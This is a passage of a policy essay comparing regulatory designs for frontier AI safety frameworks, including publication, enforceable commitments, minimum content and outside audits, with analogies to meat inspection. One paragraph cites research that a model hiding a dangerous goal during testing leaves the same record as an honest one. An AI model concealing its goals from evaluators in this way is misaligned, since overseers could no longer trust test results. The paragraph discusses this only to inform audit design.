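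If a regulator reviewed each framework, an expert could reject an absurd threshold without the statute having to set a number. The workload is manageable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies have to publish a framework in California, whereas American meat inspectors had thousands of plants to cover. Canada requires fish processors to get their plans approved in advance, while the United States has lacked the inspectors to review plans that way.

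Advance approval would be slow for frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, revised its Californian framework three times in five months. Regulators could let a company strengthen its framework immediately and review only changes that weaken it. Someone would then have to decide whether each change strengthens or weakens the framework, and Zhu's study suggests that this takes judgement. Officials would also need enough expertise to disagree with the developer. Otherwise they would be like the meat inspectors, who were present every day but couldn't assess the plans.

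Regulators and customers need no new powers to compare companies' frameworks. If four companies name a test result and a fifth promises only to exercise judgement, they can ask the fifth why. But this works only while at least one company makes exact commitments, and each company can justify a weaker promise by pointing to the others. Privacy policies are again a discouraging example. *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016) found that only 27% of 249 policies claimed to follow a specific outside guideline, and that those policies were generally inconsistent with it. Comparison should work better for frontier frameworks because there are few enough for researchers to read them all, but researchers can't make a company change anything.

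A rule against weakening a framework without giving reasons would make it harder for a company to replace exact wording with vague wording. California's version is too weak for this because it lets a company explain a change after making it. A stronger rule would make the company list every weakened commitment and wait 30 days before relying on the change. This might also stop the company from moving a threshold while testing a model against it. But companies will be more careful about making promises they can't easily take back, so the rule would work best alongside minimum content requirements that prevent frameworks from being vague from the start.

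### Four designs, from weakest to strictest

A government, or a group of governments, could combine these duties in four main ways.

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only | Having no public policy, or withdrawing one | Some staff time | In effect, the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise, since nobody enforced the rest of it |
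| Publish and follow | Openly breaking a clear promise | Legal work, and probably vaguer promises | California and New York, with Anthropic's support for California's bill |
| Publish and follow, with minimum content | Leaving out a major risk or avoiding measurable thresholds | Expert regulators, and requirements that may go out of date | Partly the EU, whose Code has the content but makes publication conditional; OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI have signed its safety chapter |
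| The same, with outside verification | Secretly skipping a promised step | Access to confidential data, and scarce auditors | Nobody in full; Illinois has added yearly audits to California's text |

Publishing alone gives researchers something to compare, but it adds no fine to the invented company's sum.

The duty to follow the framework makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which Senator Wiener gave as a purpose of SB 53, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The legislature's analysts called the bill "very light-touch" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection), but *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, argues that its costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. The article also argues that an employee facing dismissal could delay it for months by filing a weak whistleblower claim. That is a fair concern about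 the drafting, but without outside verification, employees are the people most likely to know that a company has broken its framework, so reducing their protection would make the law a weaker deterrent.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores the law against ten principles and finds that it fully satisfies none of them. The analysis rates accountability as vague, partly because the law requires no independent audit.

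Minimum content requirements address vague wording, but a company can still write an excellent framework and secretly ignore it. Outside verification raises the chance of being caught. Suppose a yearly audit would catch the invented company half the time. With the EU's maximum fine, the expected penalty for skipping the safeguard would be $750 million, well above the $300 million cost of waiting. With Illinois's maximum fine of $3 million, it would be only $1.5 million. But Illinois also requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. If the reputational damage from exposure cost the company $1 billion, the audit would add an expected loss of $500 million, and the company would wait.

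A small fine can be enough to stop a race to the bottom if outsiders reliably learn about breaches and care about them. A larger fine makes the result depend less on customers' reactions. The EU has a large fine and Illinois has a yearly compliance audit, but neither has both.

Verification has its own weaknesses. Coglianese and Lazer expect auditors whom firms choose and pay to be at least slightly lenient. California's legislators had planned to wait until 2030 for audits so that an auditing industry could grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). That industry is still small. Coglianese and Crum nonetheless consider some kind of auditing necessary, because firms may otherwise produce the required plans as a formality.

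Auditors can confirm that a company ran a test more easily than they can confirm that the model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a dangerous goal during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. In some experiments, researchers who examined a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators don't routinely get the access this requires. An audit requirement should therefore specify what auditors may examine and shouldn't present a clean report as proof that the model is safe.

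### Starting low

The case for beginning with a weak requirement is that governments might agree to it soon. They would get a common vocabulary, a set of documents to compare and some experience of what goes wrong. They could then add duties, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually perhaps need approval, as they do for rocket launches.

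Some evidence suggests that a weak minimum requirement can be strengthened later. Illinois added an audit requirement to California's text within a year, and Anthropic moved from proposing transparency alone to recommending outside evaluators as well. Since researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the risks, a detailed treaty written now could lock in the wrong requirements.

A low minimum can also hold back stricter rules and practices. New York's governor used California's text to replace a stricter bill, and Anthropic's federal draft would stop states from going further. Microsoft reviewed its framework less often once the law set a longer interval. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that early governance choices can shape later ones for a long time. By the time governments want to raise the minimum, companies will have built their compliance programmes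 around it and may resist paying to change them.

An international minimum would be especially hard to raise. ARI notes that state legislatures can correct their laws fairly quickly, while Congress can take years even when most people agree. A treaty usually needs the consent of many governments, so one country with a successful AI company could block an improvement. The agreement should therefore set a date for adding outside verification, name a body that can update the required content without a new treaty, and state that countries may impose stricter duties.

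That body would need clear authority from the beginning. The US Department of Agriculture required meat plants to write safety plans and meet limits on *Salmonella*. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the limits exceeded the powers Congress had given the department, partly because they measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. Plants still had to write and follow their plans, but the department had lost its legal basis for one of the few direct checks on whether those plans worked.
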